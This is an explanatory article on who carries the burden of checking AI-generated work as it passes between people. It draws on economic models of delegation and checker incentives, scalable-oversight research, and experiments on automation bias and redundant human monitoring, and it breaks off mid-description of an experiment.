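# Who bears the burden of verifying AI output when it passes between people

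## What the verification burden is and who can carry it

The verification burden is the time, attention, expertise and blame involved in checking whether a piece of work is right. Somebody has to carry it whenever one person uses another's work. Generative AI (software such as chatbots and coding agents that produces text, code or images on request) has made it more important to settle who does, because it reduces the effort of producing work much more than the effort of checking it. The person who has to check the work is often someone other than the person who wrote the prompt.

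A review chain is the sequence of people and tools a piece of work passes through between production and use. The sender is the person who has an AI produce work and passes it on under their own name. A recipient is anyone who receives the work, including reviewers, colleagues and end users. An escaped error is one that passes every check and is still in the work when someone uses it.

### Four parts that can come apart

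Time is the easiest part of the burden to measure, because we can count the minutes it takes to look up a reference or run a test. Attention is harder to measure, since a reviewer with plenty of time can still skim. It is also limited. A person who supervises many AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can watch only a fraction of what they do, which is why *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource in oversight. Expertise is the knowledge that lets someone recognise an error, or at least know where to look for one. Blame is what a person faces after an error is missed, such as a reprimand, a lawsuit, or the loss of colleagues' trust in their work.

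The effort of verification, the expertise it requires and the blame for mistakes can fall to different people. A junior analyst may spend an afternoon checking the figures in a report that carries a manager's signature. The analyst supplies the time and attention, the manager will take the blame, and an accountant whom neither of them asked may have the expertise.

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, describe a real division of this kind in a first-year economics course at a UK university. The lecturer uploaded slides and readings to Google's NotebookLM, a tool that generates material from a given set of documents, and used it to make podcasts, lists of questions and study guides. A graduate teaching assistant then compared every output with the course documents, checking, for example, whether definitions matched the slides and whether the documents supported the quiz answers.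 The assistant also regenerated vague sections. Students received the result under the label "AI-generated and academically verified". The lecturer got the material with little effort, while the assistant had to check it and answer for it by name.

Dang and Nguyen use the term "judgement burden" for the expertise and effort a learner must supply to tell usable AI output from unusable output before learning from it. The burden depends on how much the quality of the output varies and on who is responsible for checking it. They argue that it is heaviest for those with the least expertise, because checking requires subject knowledge that weaker students lack. They add that the assistant's work moved the burden without removing it, and that universities' workload records tend to omit such work.

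Problems arise when an organisation holds someone responsible for AI output without making sure they have the expertise to check it. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, notes, drawing on earlier research, that rules requiring human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot do the checking. The work then remains unchecked even though someone is formally responsible for it.

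### Who can carry it

The sender is the obvious person to verify AI output, because one check at the start serves everyone further along the chain, and the sender knows what they asked the AI to do and which sources they gave it. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, workers described cross-checking as a routine step before they used or shared AI-assisted work. One relied on Google for research, and another went back to statutes and government reports. On this account, verifying a claim means rebuilding a justification that other people can inspect, since a client may ask where the claim came from. Even a true claim can fail this standard if nobody can trace its source. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI developers about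 their own projects. It holds whoever directed the work and accepted its results accountable for all of it, however much the AI did.

If the sender doesn't check AI output, the next reader has to. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked Microsoft employees what they expect of colleagues who share AI-supported work, and summed up one group of complaints as "Your saving is the reader's bill". A sender who adds a note reading "please verify" discloses that the work is unchecked but still leaves the checking to the recipient. Some respondents, however, accepted rough AI drafts when the sender specified what the draft was for and what still needed checking.

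An appointed reviewer is someone whose job is to check, such as an editor, an auditor or a senior programmer. The appointment makes them responsible for checking but does not guarantee them the time to do it. The end user, who may be a student, a customer or a patient, comes after the reviewer. End users sometimes know a decisive fact that nobody before them knew (a patient knows which tablets she actually takes), but they generally have the least expertise and the least chance to ask the sender questions.

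The AI tool can also do part of the verification by searching for a source, running tests or comparing a draft with the documents behind it, which is easier when the documents form a fixed set, as in the economics course. But the blame stays with a person, because a tool has no job or reputation to lose. Recipients also don't always accept an AI check as a review. Some of the employees whom Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed objected when coworkers ran a generic AI check on their code instead of reading it, since they could have run the same check themselves.

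### Code review and peer review

Software teams and scientific journals both rely on appointed reviewers, and both leave records that researchers can study. In code review, programmers check one another's changes before someone merges them into the shared code. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, which shows the lines it would add and remove. One or more colleagues read it, ask questions, request corrections and approve it. Automated tests usually run as well, but they find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Written comments offer a crude way to distinguish scrutiny from formality. A substantive review is one in which a human wrote at least one comment, and a silent approval is a human approval without any comment. The measure is crude because a silent approver may have read every line and found nothing wrong, or may have only glanced at the title. The load on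 reviewers is growing. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

In scientific peer review, a journal or conference sends a submitted paper to a few researchers in the field, who usually work unpaid and anonymously, and an editor or committee decides based on their reports. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) lists novelty, significance and validity as the main things reviewers judge. Validity means that the evidence, methods and reasoning support the claims. A reviewer can sometimes form a first view of novelty and significance from the abstract and a figure, but validity takes much longer to judge. The reviewer has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, and work out whether the evidence supports the claim. The author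 has already worked out how these fit together, but everyone who later checks the paper has to reconstruct it. Authors bear more of the blame, though, because their names are on the paper and the reviewers' usually are not.

### What AI changes

Writing used to force an author to do some checking. Someone drafting a paragraph on a tax rule had to find the rule, read it and put it into their own words, and a misreading often showed when the next sentence didn't follow. Readers could also treat effort as a rough signal of care. Ma argues that in science, the effort of producing a plausible paper acted as a filter, and authorship signaled seriousness because it took work. AI reduces that effort, so an author can now skip structuring an argument and still have a paper that reads as if someone had done it.

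Ma argues that reviewers can keep up only while *c* × *V* ≤ *K*, where *c* is the hours needed to check one paper, *V* is the number of papers that arrive, and *K* is the total hours reviewers have. AI raises *V* sharply but has so far done little to lower *c*. Ma doubts that better models alone will solve the problem, because a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, while a better checker must still check them one at a time, and careless authors can still use worse tools. The argument is weakest where software can check work mechanically, as it can for mathematical proofs written in the formal language Lean. Ma concedes that other sciences have no such standard of proof. The argument also rests partly on tests in which automated checkers missed many errors in manuscripts, and such results can quickly become outdated.

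The verification burden also affects people who do not use AI. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, reviewers who cannot tell which submissions came from a machine have to suspect all of them, so even work that a person wrote unaided takes more effort to review. The paper also describes how overloaded institutions keep operating. Reviewers approve submissions in batches or judge them by the applicant's affiliation and reputation, and from outside the institution seems to function normally. Third parties suffer the consequences of the errors that get through, and applicants without a well-known name are put at a further disadvantage.

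Inside a company, the verification burden typically comes from a polished document that nobody has read. One of the Microsoft employees described drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics". People now use the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to correct, interpret or redo it.

The problem is older than AI. In *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, Grudin (1988) examined why so much software for computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), which groups use together, disappointed its makers. One reason was that the people who did the extra work were not the people who benefited. His first example is automatic meeting scheduling, which benefits the manager who calls the meeting but works only if all the subordinates keep electronic calendars that they would not otherwise keep. The people who decide to build such features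 tend to be managers, so they easily see the benefit and overlook the work. Recorded voice messages have the same fault. The speaker saves time because speaking is faster than typing, but the listener cannot skim a recording and has to hear all of it to be sure that nothing in it matters.

Grudin thought people would tolerate the imbalance in some circumstances: when everyone speaks and listens about equally, when no alternative exists, or, less predictably, when the speaker outranks the listener. The same circumstances can arise with AI drafts. Choudhuri and colleagues treat workslop as a new case of the older problem, in which a technology benefits one person by passing work to another who does not share the benefit. The analogy fails in one important way, because an AI writing tool needs no cooperation from recipients. A meeting scheduler fails if subordinates ignore it, so the people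 who carried the burden could in effect veto it. The sender of an AI draft keeps saving time even if recipients are unhappy, and nothing in the tool itself corrects the imbalance.

### Terms for lapses in checking

Long before chatbots, psychologists had names for several ways people fail to check machines. Automation complacency is monitoring a machine less because it is usually right. The term comes from aviation, where incident investigators in the 1970s used "complacency" for crews who assumed without looking that all was well. Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced that term in the 1990s in their work on computerised decision aids. Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where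 a person acts on bad advice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. The difference still matters when someone reads an AI-drafted report. A complacent reader never opens the sources, while a reader with automation bias may hesitate over a figure, ask the AI whether it is correct, and take the answer as proof.

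Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) coined the term in a study of people clapping and shouting in groups, and compared the effect to the way responsibility seems to divide among witnesses to an emergency. Checking is closer to the emergency than to the clapping, because one person who finds an error and reports it has found it for everybody, whereas each extra person clapping adds noise. A recipient who expects someone else to check therefore has a better excuse for not checking than someone in a group has for clapping less.

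Organisations have ways to keep a second checker from relying on the first. In a blinded check, the second person works without seeing the first person's findings, which they would know in a nonblinded check. Organisations can also place known errors, called sentinel items, among ordinary items to test or reward the checker.

Scalable oversight is the AI safety field's term for methods by which people supervise AI on work they could not judge reliably, or would not have time to judge, without help. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats the verification burden as a shortage of time and attention. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Asking people whether they have lost anything would be a good check, but the robot cannot ask every time, so it has to learn from rare answers. *Measuring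 Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) is concerned with a shortage of expertise, and defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Neither definition covers blame. Bodkin and colleagues compare the two and argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human overseers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

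*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the proposed methods shift the burden to different people or models. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward modelling gives part of the judging to other trained models. Process reward models score each step of reasoning, so somebody has to supply judgements about the steps.

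### A memo with forty claims

In a simplified example, an employee has an AI draft a memo containing 40 factual claims and sends it to six colleagues. Two of the claims are wrong, and nothing in the text shows which ones. Anyone can check a claim in three minutes, and a check always gives the right answer. In practice, some claims take an hour to check, and some checkers lack the expertise to settle them at all.

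The sender could check everything in two hours. If the sender doesn't, and all six recipients check the whole memo, they spend twelve hours in total, ten of them duplicating work. The six could instead split the claims and spend twenty minutes each, for two hours in total, but somebody would have to organise it. A recipient who checks five claims at random spends 15 minutes and has about a 24% chance of picking at least one of the two wrong ones. If each recipient assumes that another has done the checking, nobody checks, and both wrong claims become escaped errors.

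## What economic models predict about who checks

In economists' models, people keep checking until the effort of checking a little more would outweigh the benefit to themselves. They take into account the trouble that checking saves others only if someone gives them a reason to. A review chain can therefore pass on unchecked work even when everyone in it is rational, honest and well informed.

### Checking once or many times

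The case for checking early rests mostly on the number of later readers. Each of them has to reconstruct a paper's argument afresh, so anything that makes a check easier saves every reader the same amount of work. Ma therefore proposes that authors take on the extra work of publishing a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a graph of its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions that shows which of them support which.

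For the 40-claim memo, a two-hour check by the sender saves ten hours overall if all six recipients would otherwise have checked everything. The saving shrinks if fewer recipients would have checked, and falls to zero if only one would have. If none would have, the sender's check saves no work, but it does catch errors that would otherwise have gone uncaught.

The argument fails when the sender lacks the expertise. Suppose the sender is new to the subject and needs 18 minutes for each claim instead of three. The sender then takes twelve hours to check the memo, as long as all six recipients combined, while one recipient with the right background could check it in two. The sender may also miss errors. If the sender has a 70% chance of catching each of the two wrong claims, there is a 51% chance that at least one remains. Ma's blueprints have the same limit, since breaking an argument into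 parts takes expert judgement. Recipients also usually cannot see whether the sender checked, so a careful recipient repeats the work and no time is saved.

Even a competent sender has only a weak reason to check, because the sender spends the two hours and other people get most of the benefit. Economists who study accident law typically put liability on the "least-cost avoider", the person who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian derives this rule for a system whose reliability depends on everyone's total effort. The person with the lowest cost of preventing failure should face a fine equal to the losses that failure imposes on the others. For the memo, that person is normally the sender. If the real expert is a recipient, fining the sender leads to slow and poor checking. Varian adds that the rule is correct only in rather special circumstances,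 and that generous compensation can give people a reason to seek injury.

### Doing the work, delegating it or delegating and checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. The worker delegates with probability *d* and checks with effort *s*. Let *M* be the cost of doing the task by hand, *A* the cost of running the AI, *k*(*s*) the cost of checking, *a* the chance that the AI gets the task right, and *φ*(*s*) the chance that checking finds an error if there is one. The worker's expected cost is then

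(1 − *d*) × *M* + *d* × [*A* + *k*(*s*) + (1 − *a*) × *φ*(*s*) × *M*].

The last term is the cost of redoing the task after finding an error. A worker who finds an error bears this cost in addition to the cost of checking.

The worker's payoff is the gain from success minus the loss from failure and this cost. For any given level of checking, the payoff is linear in *d*, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. That leaves three ways of working: by hand, by AI without checking, and by AI with checking. A worker close to the boundary between two of them can switch completely after a tiny change in ability.

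In the paper's illustrative example, the worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, and gets the task right 75% of the time by hand. The AI gets it right 65% of the time and costs nothing to run. Working by hand is therefore worth 4.5 − *M* to the worker, where *M* is the cost of doing the task by hand, and passing on unread AI output is worth 3.1. A worker who is too poor at checking for it to be worthwhile will do the task by hand if *M* is 1.39 but pass on unread AI output if *M* is 1.41. The employer has more at stake, with a gain of 14 from success, a loss of 12 from failure, and 30% of the worker's cost. The switch to AI output lowers the value of the work to the employer from about 7.1 to 4.9, but barely changes the worker's payoff, because both options are worth the same to the worker when *M* is 1.4.

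Workers who are better at checking can also switch abruptly to delegating. For example, a worker for whom *M* is 1 switches from working by hand to delegating with checks once they can find about 35% of the AI's errors. Success then falls from 75% to about 74%, so the worker's improvement at checking leaves the employer slightly worse off. Among workers in this example who already delegate, checking effort rises gradually from zero as ability improves. The decision to delegate changes suddenly, and a weak checker who makes it goes straight from working by hand to delegating without any checks.

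If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, weak checkers start passing on unread output at *M* = 0.7 instead of 1.4. Those with *M* between 0.7 and 1.4 therefore stop reading the output, and their accuracy falls from 75% to 70%.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to a real clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician was fully right on 17 cases alone and on 15 with the AI, while the AI alone was right on 14. Working with the AI took about a third less time. The fitted model implies that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. They offer this as a demonstration of the method, not a test, and a difference of one or two cases could easily be chance.

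They also find that when employers can observe checking, paying for it leads more workers to delegate to AI and check the output. Often employers can't observe it, since reading a page closely looks the same as staring at it. Employers could pay for results instead.

### Incentive collapse

Suppose a checker earns *R* for every item that turns out to be correct. The AI errs on a fraction *p* of items. The checker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which catches an AI error with probability *e* and costs the checker *e*²/2. An item ends up wrong only if the AI errs and the checker misses it, so the checker's expected payoff per item is

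*R* × [1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises the checker's expected pay at the rate *Rp* and the cost of effort at the rate *e*, so the checker stops where the two are equal, at *e* = *Rp*. To hold effort at 0.5, the employer has to pay *R* = 5 when the AI errs one time in ten and *R* = 50 when it errs one time in a hundred. The effort costs the checker 0.125 in both cases. Nearly all of the pay is for items that the AI got right without help.

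Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, described this problem in 2025 and named it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of their work that staff wrote with help from generative AI, a rational firm may respond by delaying adoption, accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others. The formula shows why that helps. If the AI errs on 1% of items, but all the errors fall within a tenth of the items and the checker can identify that tenth, the error rate there is 10%, and *R* = 5 is enough.

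Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more general results in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items and the checker is indifferent to risk, keeping effort above any fixed level requires expected pay that grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. Random spot checks don't help, because a sampled item is no more likely than any other to contain an AI error. For every other rule based only on accuracy, such as a bonus for reaching a target, they prove a weaker bound, which grows with the logarithm of 1/*p* if the checker is indifferent to risk. When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the first bound rises tenfold and the second only doubles, but both grow without limit as errors become rarer.

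The second result is limited because its proof requires one payment rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can design a rule for it. For example (this example is not from the paper), if *p* = 0.01, the employer could offer about 82 for each batch of 100 items that contains no errors. This also holds effort at 0.5, and it costs about 0.50 per item on average instead of about 50. But the employer then has to find out whether all 100 items are right, which is the job it hired the checker to do. A checker who puts in the agreed effort also loses the bonus about four times in ten, which few people would accept.

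Both theorems also assume that pay is never negative. A fine of 50 for each wrong item would keep effort at 0.5 when *p* = 0.01, and the checker would expect to lose only 0.25 per item in fines. Dismissal and lawsuits can work the same way. However, the required fine grows as errors become rarer, and eventually exceeds what an employer could collect from the checker.

Less checking does not always let more errors through, though. Suppose *R* stays at 5 while the AI improves. When the AI errs on 20% of items, the checker makes full effort and catches every error. At 10%, the checker catches half the errors, so 5% of items end up wrong. At 1%, the checker hardly looks, but only about 1% of items end up wrong. The incentive problem is therefore worst when the AI is accurate enough to discourage checking but not yet accurate enough to go unchecked, or when a single rare error would be very damaging.

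### Paying people to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel items as the remedy. On a randomly chosen fraction of items, the employer replaces the AI's answer with a wrong one, keeps the right answer on file, and pays a bonus if the checker corrects it. With the same effort cost as before, the checker's best effort is

*e* = sentinel rate × utility of the bonus.

The checker's effort no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If 5% of items are sentinels and the bonus is worth 10 to the checker, effort is 0.5 and the expected bonus is 0.25 per item, whether the AI errs on one item in ten or one in ten thousand. Ordinary test questions, where the employer knows the answer but the AI's suggestion is usually right, don't have this effect because a checker can pass most of them by agreeing with the AI.

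The scheme works only if checkers can't recognise a sentinel before checking it. If they can, they check only the sentinels. Partial suspicion does less damage, because how hard they check an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. The safest sentinels are real AI mistakes that somebody corrected earlier, but the employer needs a stock of them, and an AI that rarely errs supplies few. Invented errors are easy to produce in bulk but may look unlike the AI's own. Numerical answers are also awkward to alter, because a careful checker might accept a small change, while a large one stands out.

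Each sentinel also costs money to make and uses checking time on an item whose answer the employer already has. In a company, somebody must also remove any uncaught planted errors before the work goes out. This is manageable on a data-labelling platform, where items are short and plentiful, but much harder with a legal brief or a colleague's memo, where a planted falsehood could mislead people who didn't know it was a test.

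Yin and colleagues tested the method in simulations with opinion-survey and protein data. It reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives with a budget about 70% to 80% smaller. It still did better when the simulated checkers put in only a quarter to three quarters of the effort the theory predicts. But because the checkers were simulated and always responded to the bonus to some degree, the results provide little evidence of how real people would react to planted errors.

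### Adding more checkers

An organisation can add a second checker instead of paying the first one more. If each checker independently catches 70% of errors, two catch 91% and three catch 97.3%, since an error escapes only if all of them miss it. These figures hold only if people check as hard when others are also checking as they would alone.

An illustrative calculation, not taken from any published paper, shows what can happen if they don't. The expected loss from leaving an item unchecked is *x*, and each checker bears the whole of any loss. Effort *e* costs *e*²/2, as before. A lone checker minimises *x*(1 − *e*) + *e*²/2 and chooses *e* = *x*. With two checkers, each knows that the other may catch the error, so each chooses *x* × (1 − the other's effort). If both behave alike, each chooses *x*/(1 + *x*).

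At *x* = 0.7, a lone checker misses 30% of errors. Two checkers each make an effort of only about 0.41 and together miss about 35%. At *x* = 0.4, one checker misses 60% and two miss 51%. A second checker reduces missed errors only when *x* is below about 0.62. The table shows the share of errors missed with up to four checkers.

| Number of checkers | Each always catches 70% | Effort responds, *x* = 0.7 | Effort responds, *x* = 0.4 |
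|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 9% | 35% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 31% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 28% | 40% |

When the stakes are high enough for a lone checker to work hard, it takes four people to do slightly better than one. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, proves the general result that each added team member lowers everyone's effort, and that whether the system becomes safer depends on how steeply the cost of effort changes as people relax. With the cost function used here, a checker who works hard alone is the most likely to ease off when a colleague joins, and Cheng's condition means that an extra checker helps only where each person already misses more than half the errors.

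The result depends on several assumptions, most of all the one about blame. In the illustration, each checker suffers the full loss. If two checkers split it equally, as colleagues who share responsibility might, they miss about 55% of errors at *x* = 0.7, and they do worse than one checker at every value of *x* up to 1. A manager who adds a reviewer and divides the responsibility has probably made checking less effective, at least if the checkers behave as the model assumes.

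Even when effort stays constant, the value of a second checker also depends on whether the two miss different errors. Two checkers who each catch 70% of errors may both be catching the same obvious ones, in which case the second adds nothing.

Varian shows that when only total effort counts, reliability is the same or lower if people act in turn, with the second seeing what the first did, than if they act at the same time. In the illustration, however, the effect can go either way. At *x* = 0.4, checking in turn raises the share of missed errors from 51% to 57%, because the first person leaves work for the second. At *x* = 0.7, the first person does nothing and the second checks as hard as someone working alone, so the share falls from 35% to 30%. In practice, second checkers usually see an approval but not the effort behind it, and experiments have tested how they respond.

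Reliability also depends on how the checkers divide the work. In Varian's total-effort case, adding identical people leaves reliability unchanged, because each newcomer's effort replaces somebody else's. If the people differ, the one with the most to gain relative to the burden of checking does all the checking. Splitting the memo's 40 claims among six recipients creates what he calls a weakest-link problem, in which reliability depends on the least careful person. Reliability then falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone careless.

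A similar result comes from blockchains, where computers called validators stake money and earn rewards for catching false claims about transactions. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, study a system in which one honest check is enough to stop a theft. In their numerical example, a single validator would check about 99.9% of the time. With twelve, each checks about 44% of the time, and the chance that at least one checks is still 99.9%. Adding validators also makes false claims more frequent, so the system is safest with the fewest validators needed to run it. The parallel with AI drafts is loose because the sender in this model is a thief who cheats more when others check less. A careless colleague is not trying to deceive anyone, though a sender who checks less because the recipients seem thorough behaves in a similar way.

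Mamageishvili and Felten also arrive at something close to a sentinel scheme, in which validators would always check if the system's designer posted enough false claims of its own. The two also examine a rule that requires validators to publish their results at random times. A validator can't tell whether a result is due without doing the computation, so the rule gives validators a reason to check even when there are no false claims to find.

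### Rewarding care at the start of the chain

If extra checkers check less carefully, the first person's care matters more, but later review can make that care hard to reward. *Washed Out by the Crowd* (Ye, 2026) models an analyst whose hidden effort makes an initial report more likely to be right, followed by reviewers who may change it. The employer sees only part of the record. It may learn whether the final version was correct, or be able to compare the first version with the last.

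Two probabilities determine whether a bonus is better based on a correct final report or on agreement between the first and last versions. Preservation is the chance that a correct first report survives review, and repair is the chance that reviewers fix a wrong one. If care raises the first report's accuracy by Δ, it raises the chance of a correct final report by Δ × (preservation − repair) and the chance of agreement by Δ × (preservation + repair − 1). If both increases are positive, agreement is the better basis whenever repair is at least one half.

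Suppose that care raises the analyst's accuracy from 60% to 80% and costs the analyst 1, and that reviewers leave a correct report unchanged 95% of the time. If reviewers repair 70% of mistakes, the final version is right 90% of the time with care and 85% without. To make care worthwhile, the employer must offer a bonus of 20 for a correct final version, but only about 7.7 for agreement between the analyst's report and the final version. If reviewers repair only 20% of mistakes, the bonus must be about 6.7 for a correct final version and about 33 for agreement. If reviewers approve everything, the two versions always agree, so a bonus for agreement gives the analyst no reason to take care.

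An employer who pays for final results weakens the sender's incentive by hiring good reviewers. Ye's model leaves out the danger that analysts will shape their reports to please the reviewers, and a bonus for agreement would encourage this. An employer who can keep the first draft and later learn the truth should judge the draft directly. Teams that overwrite drafts as they edit cannot do this.

### When work arrives faster than people can check it

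Incentives cannot give a reviewer more time. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, consider a software team in which AI agents write changes and a named person must approve each one. Let *G* be the rate at which changes arrive and *H* the rate at which that person can properly verify them. As in Ma's account of peer review, the time and attention for each item shrink once *G* exceeds *H*. When *G* far exceeds *H*, approval becomes a ritual based on quick signals such as passed tests. They call the result a responsibility vacuum because the person with the authority to approve changes no longer has the capacity to understand them, and nobody else has both the authority and the capacity.

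Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated tests makes this worse, because reviewers get more quick signals but no more time, and so read less of the code itself. But when a test reliably rules out a whole class of error, reviewers no longer have to look for it, and *H* goes up. The argument is stronger for errors that no test covers, such as code that runs without failing but does the wrong thing. The paper is conceptual and measures neither rate. It also claims that review breaks down suddenly at some threshold, but has no data to rule out a gradual decline.

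In *Flow-by-Flow*, the number of undetected errors equals the volume of work times the error rate times the share of errors that reviewers miss. If volume triples, the error rate halves, and reviewers still catch the same share of errors, undetected errors rise by half. For example, a team that reviews 100 items a week, 10% of which contain an error, and catches 70% of the errors will miss three of the ten. With AI, the team receives 300 items a week with a 5% error rate, so it misses 4.5 of 15 errors.

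Reviewers are unlikely to catch the same share of errors with a third of the time for each item. If they now catch only 40%, they find six errors and miss nine. The team's records then look reassuring, because reviewers are finding fewer errors than before in three times as much work. *Flow-by-Flow* cites patent office research that supports the link between time and quality. When examiners were promoted and given fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

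Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. If the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. These figures assume steady compound growth, which no review system will see forever, but they show why slowing the inflow achieves more in the long run than a single round of hiring.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited capacity between doing each project well and doing more projects. When the AI improves and the worker judges it accurately, the worker spends less effort on each project but completes more of them and achieves more overall, so rising volume is not harmful in itself. When the worker overrates the AI, effort falls too far, and over some range a better AI lowers total performance. Underrating the AI slows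 the gains but does not reverse them. The worker in this model has a reason to balance volume and care because they choose both. In a review chain, the sender chooses the volume and the reviewer supplies the care, so a sender who judges the AI accurately can still send too much.

Romanchuk and Bondar see three options for an organisation in this position. It can limit the flow of work to what people can verify, and lose some of the speed it bought the AI for. It can make someone responsible for whole batches or systems instead of individual items, and accept that some errors will get through. Or it can let the automated system decide and accept liability for the consequences. Only limiting the flow guarantees more checking per item. Someone responsible for a batch answers for its errors and may have no more time to find them, but has a reason to ask senders for less.

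## Experiments on people who check after a machine or a colleague

The economic models assume that people check less when they expect someone else to check too. Psychologists have tested this by asking volunteers to look for faults in simulated machinery, documents and images, and recording how much each person inspected and how many faults they found. Some volunteers check less and others do not, depending largely on whether anyone will see their individual contribution and how reliable the previous checker has seemed.

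### Two people watching one machine

This research grew out of aviation, where software took over much of the flying and left pilots to supervise it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons as they passed points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid recommended the wrong response, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, although they knew the gauges and the map were always right.

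The students with the aid still handled more of the 100 events correctly than those without it (88.7 against 83.7), so the aid helped overall. But more than half of the errors they made were on the 12 events where the aid had failed.

A cockpit usually has a second pilot, who might catch such errors. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to overlook an event that the automation had not announced or to follow a wrong instruction. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they overlooked events. The experiment counted errors without recording who had looked at what, so it couldn't show whether crew members were leaving the checking to each other.

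*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured how often people checked software's diagnoses when they believed a partner was checking them too. In a simulated chemical plant, 36 participants, nearly all students, supervised software that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers, while also ordering supplies and operating the valves of a cooling system. To verify a diagnosis, they had to click on two readings. Some worked alone, while others believed that they shared the supervision with the person at the next workstation and that only the pair's result would count, so both would get credit if either caught a fault. Of 144 diagnoses over 48 minutes, people working alone fully checked about 112, and people with a partner about 85. The gap widened during the session because lone workers checked slightly more over time and partnered workers slightly less.

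Together, the two members of a pair checked 125 diagnoses, compared with 112 for a lone worker. Two people who each checked as often as a lone worker, at moments chosen independently, would have covered about 137. The difference between the pair and the lone worker was not statistically significant, although an experiment this small could easily miss a modest gain. The software never failed during the session, so the results measure how often people checked, not whether they missed faults.

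Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, ran two further experiments in which the automation failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team's performance to count made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When people sharing the task expected feedback on their individual performance after the session, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier experiment, also found that people sharing the task checked less and missed more failures, and that expecting individual feedback reduced the effect.

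Telling people they are accountable does not always have the same effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers asked pilots to fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. The accountability the researchers imposed made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may only be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there, which is a reason to be wary of a checker's own account of what they checked.

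### Checks made one after another

In most review chains, people check one after another. In the experiment most like checking an office memo, published by Conte and Jacobs in 1997, people looked for errors in a document. Cymek (2024) recounts in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable person. They did not reduce their effort when they followed a less reliable one.

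Reading faster after a good first check is reasonable because few errors are left. But any that remain got past a good reviewer, so they are probably the harder ones to spot.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested blinded and nonblinded checks in a simulated chemical plant, where participants judged the quality of products while doing two other tasks. In the blinded version, neither the first nor the second checker did less checking than someone working alone. In the nonblinded version, second checkers saw the ratings of a highly reliable first checker and checked substantially less themselves. They did not put the saved effort into the task for which they alone were responsible. They missed more defects than people working alone, but the two checkers together still found more defects than one person did.

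For the 2024 experiments, Cymek removed the competing tasks. Participants had to find the letter E in simulated mammograms made of visual noise and ignore the letter F. Each image stayed blurred until the participant moved a small window over it, so the software could record which parts each person uncovered and for how long. A session had 320 images, of which 32 contained a total of 36 targets. A frame around each set of four images turned pink after 36 seconds, which put participants under mild pressure to move on, but they could search for as long as they liked.

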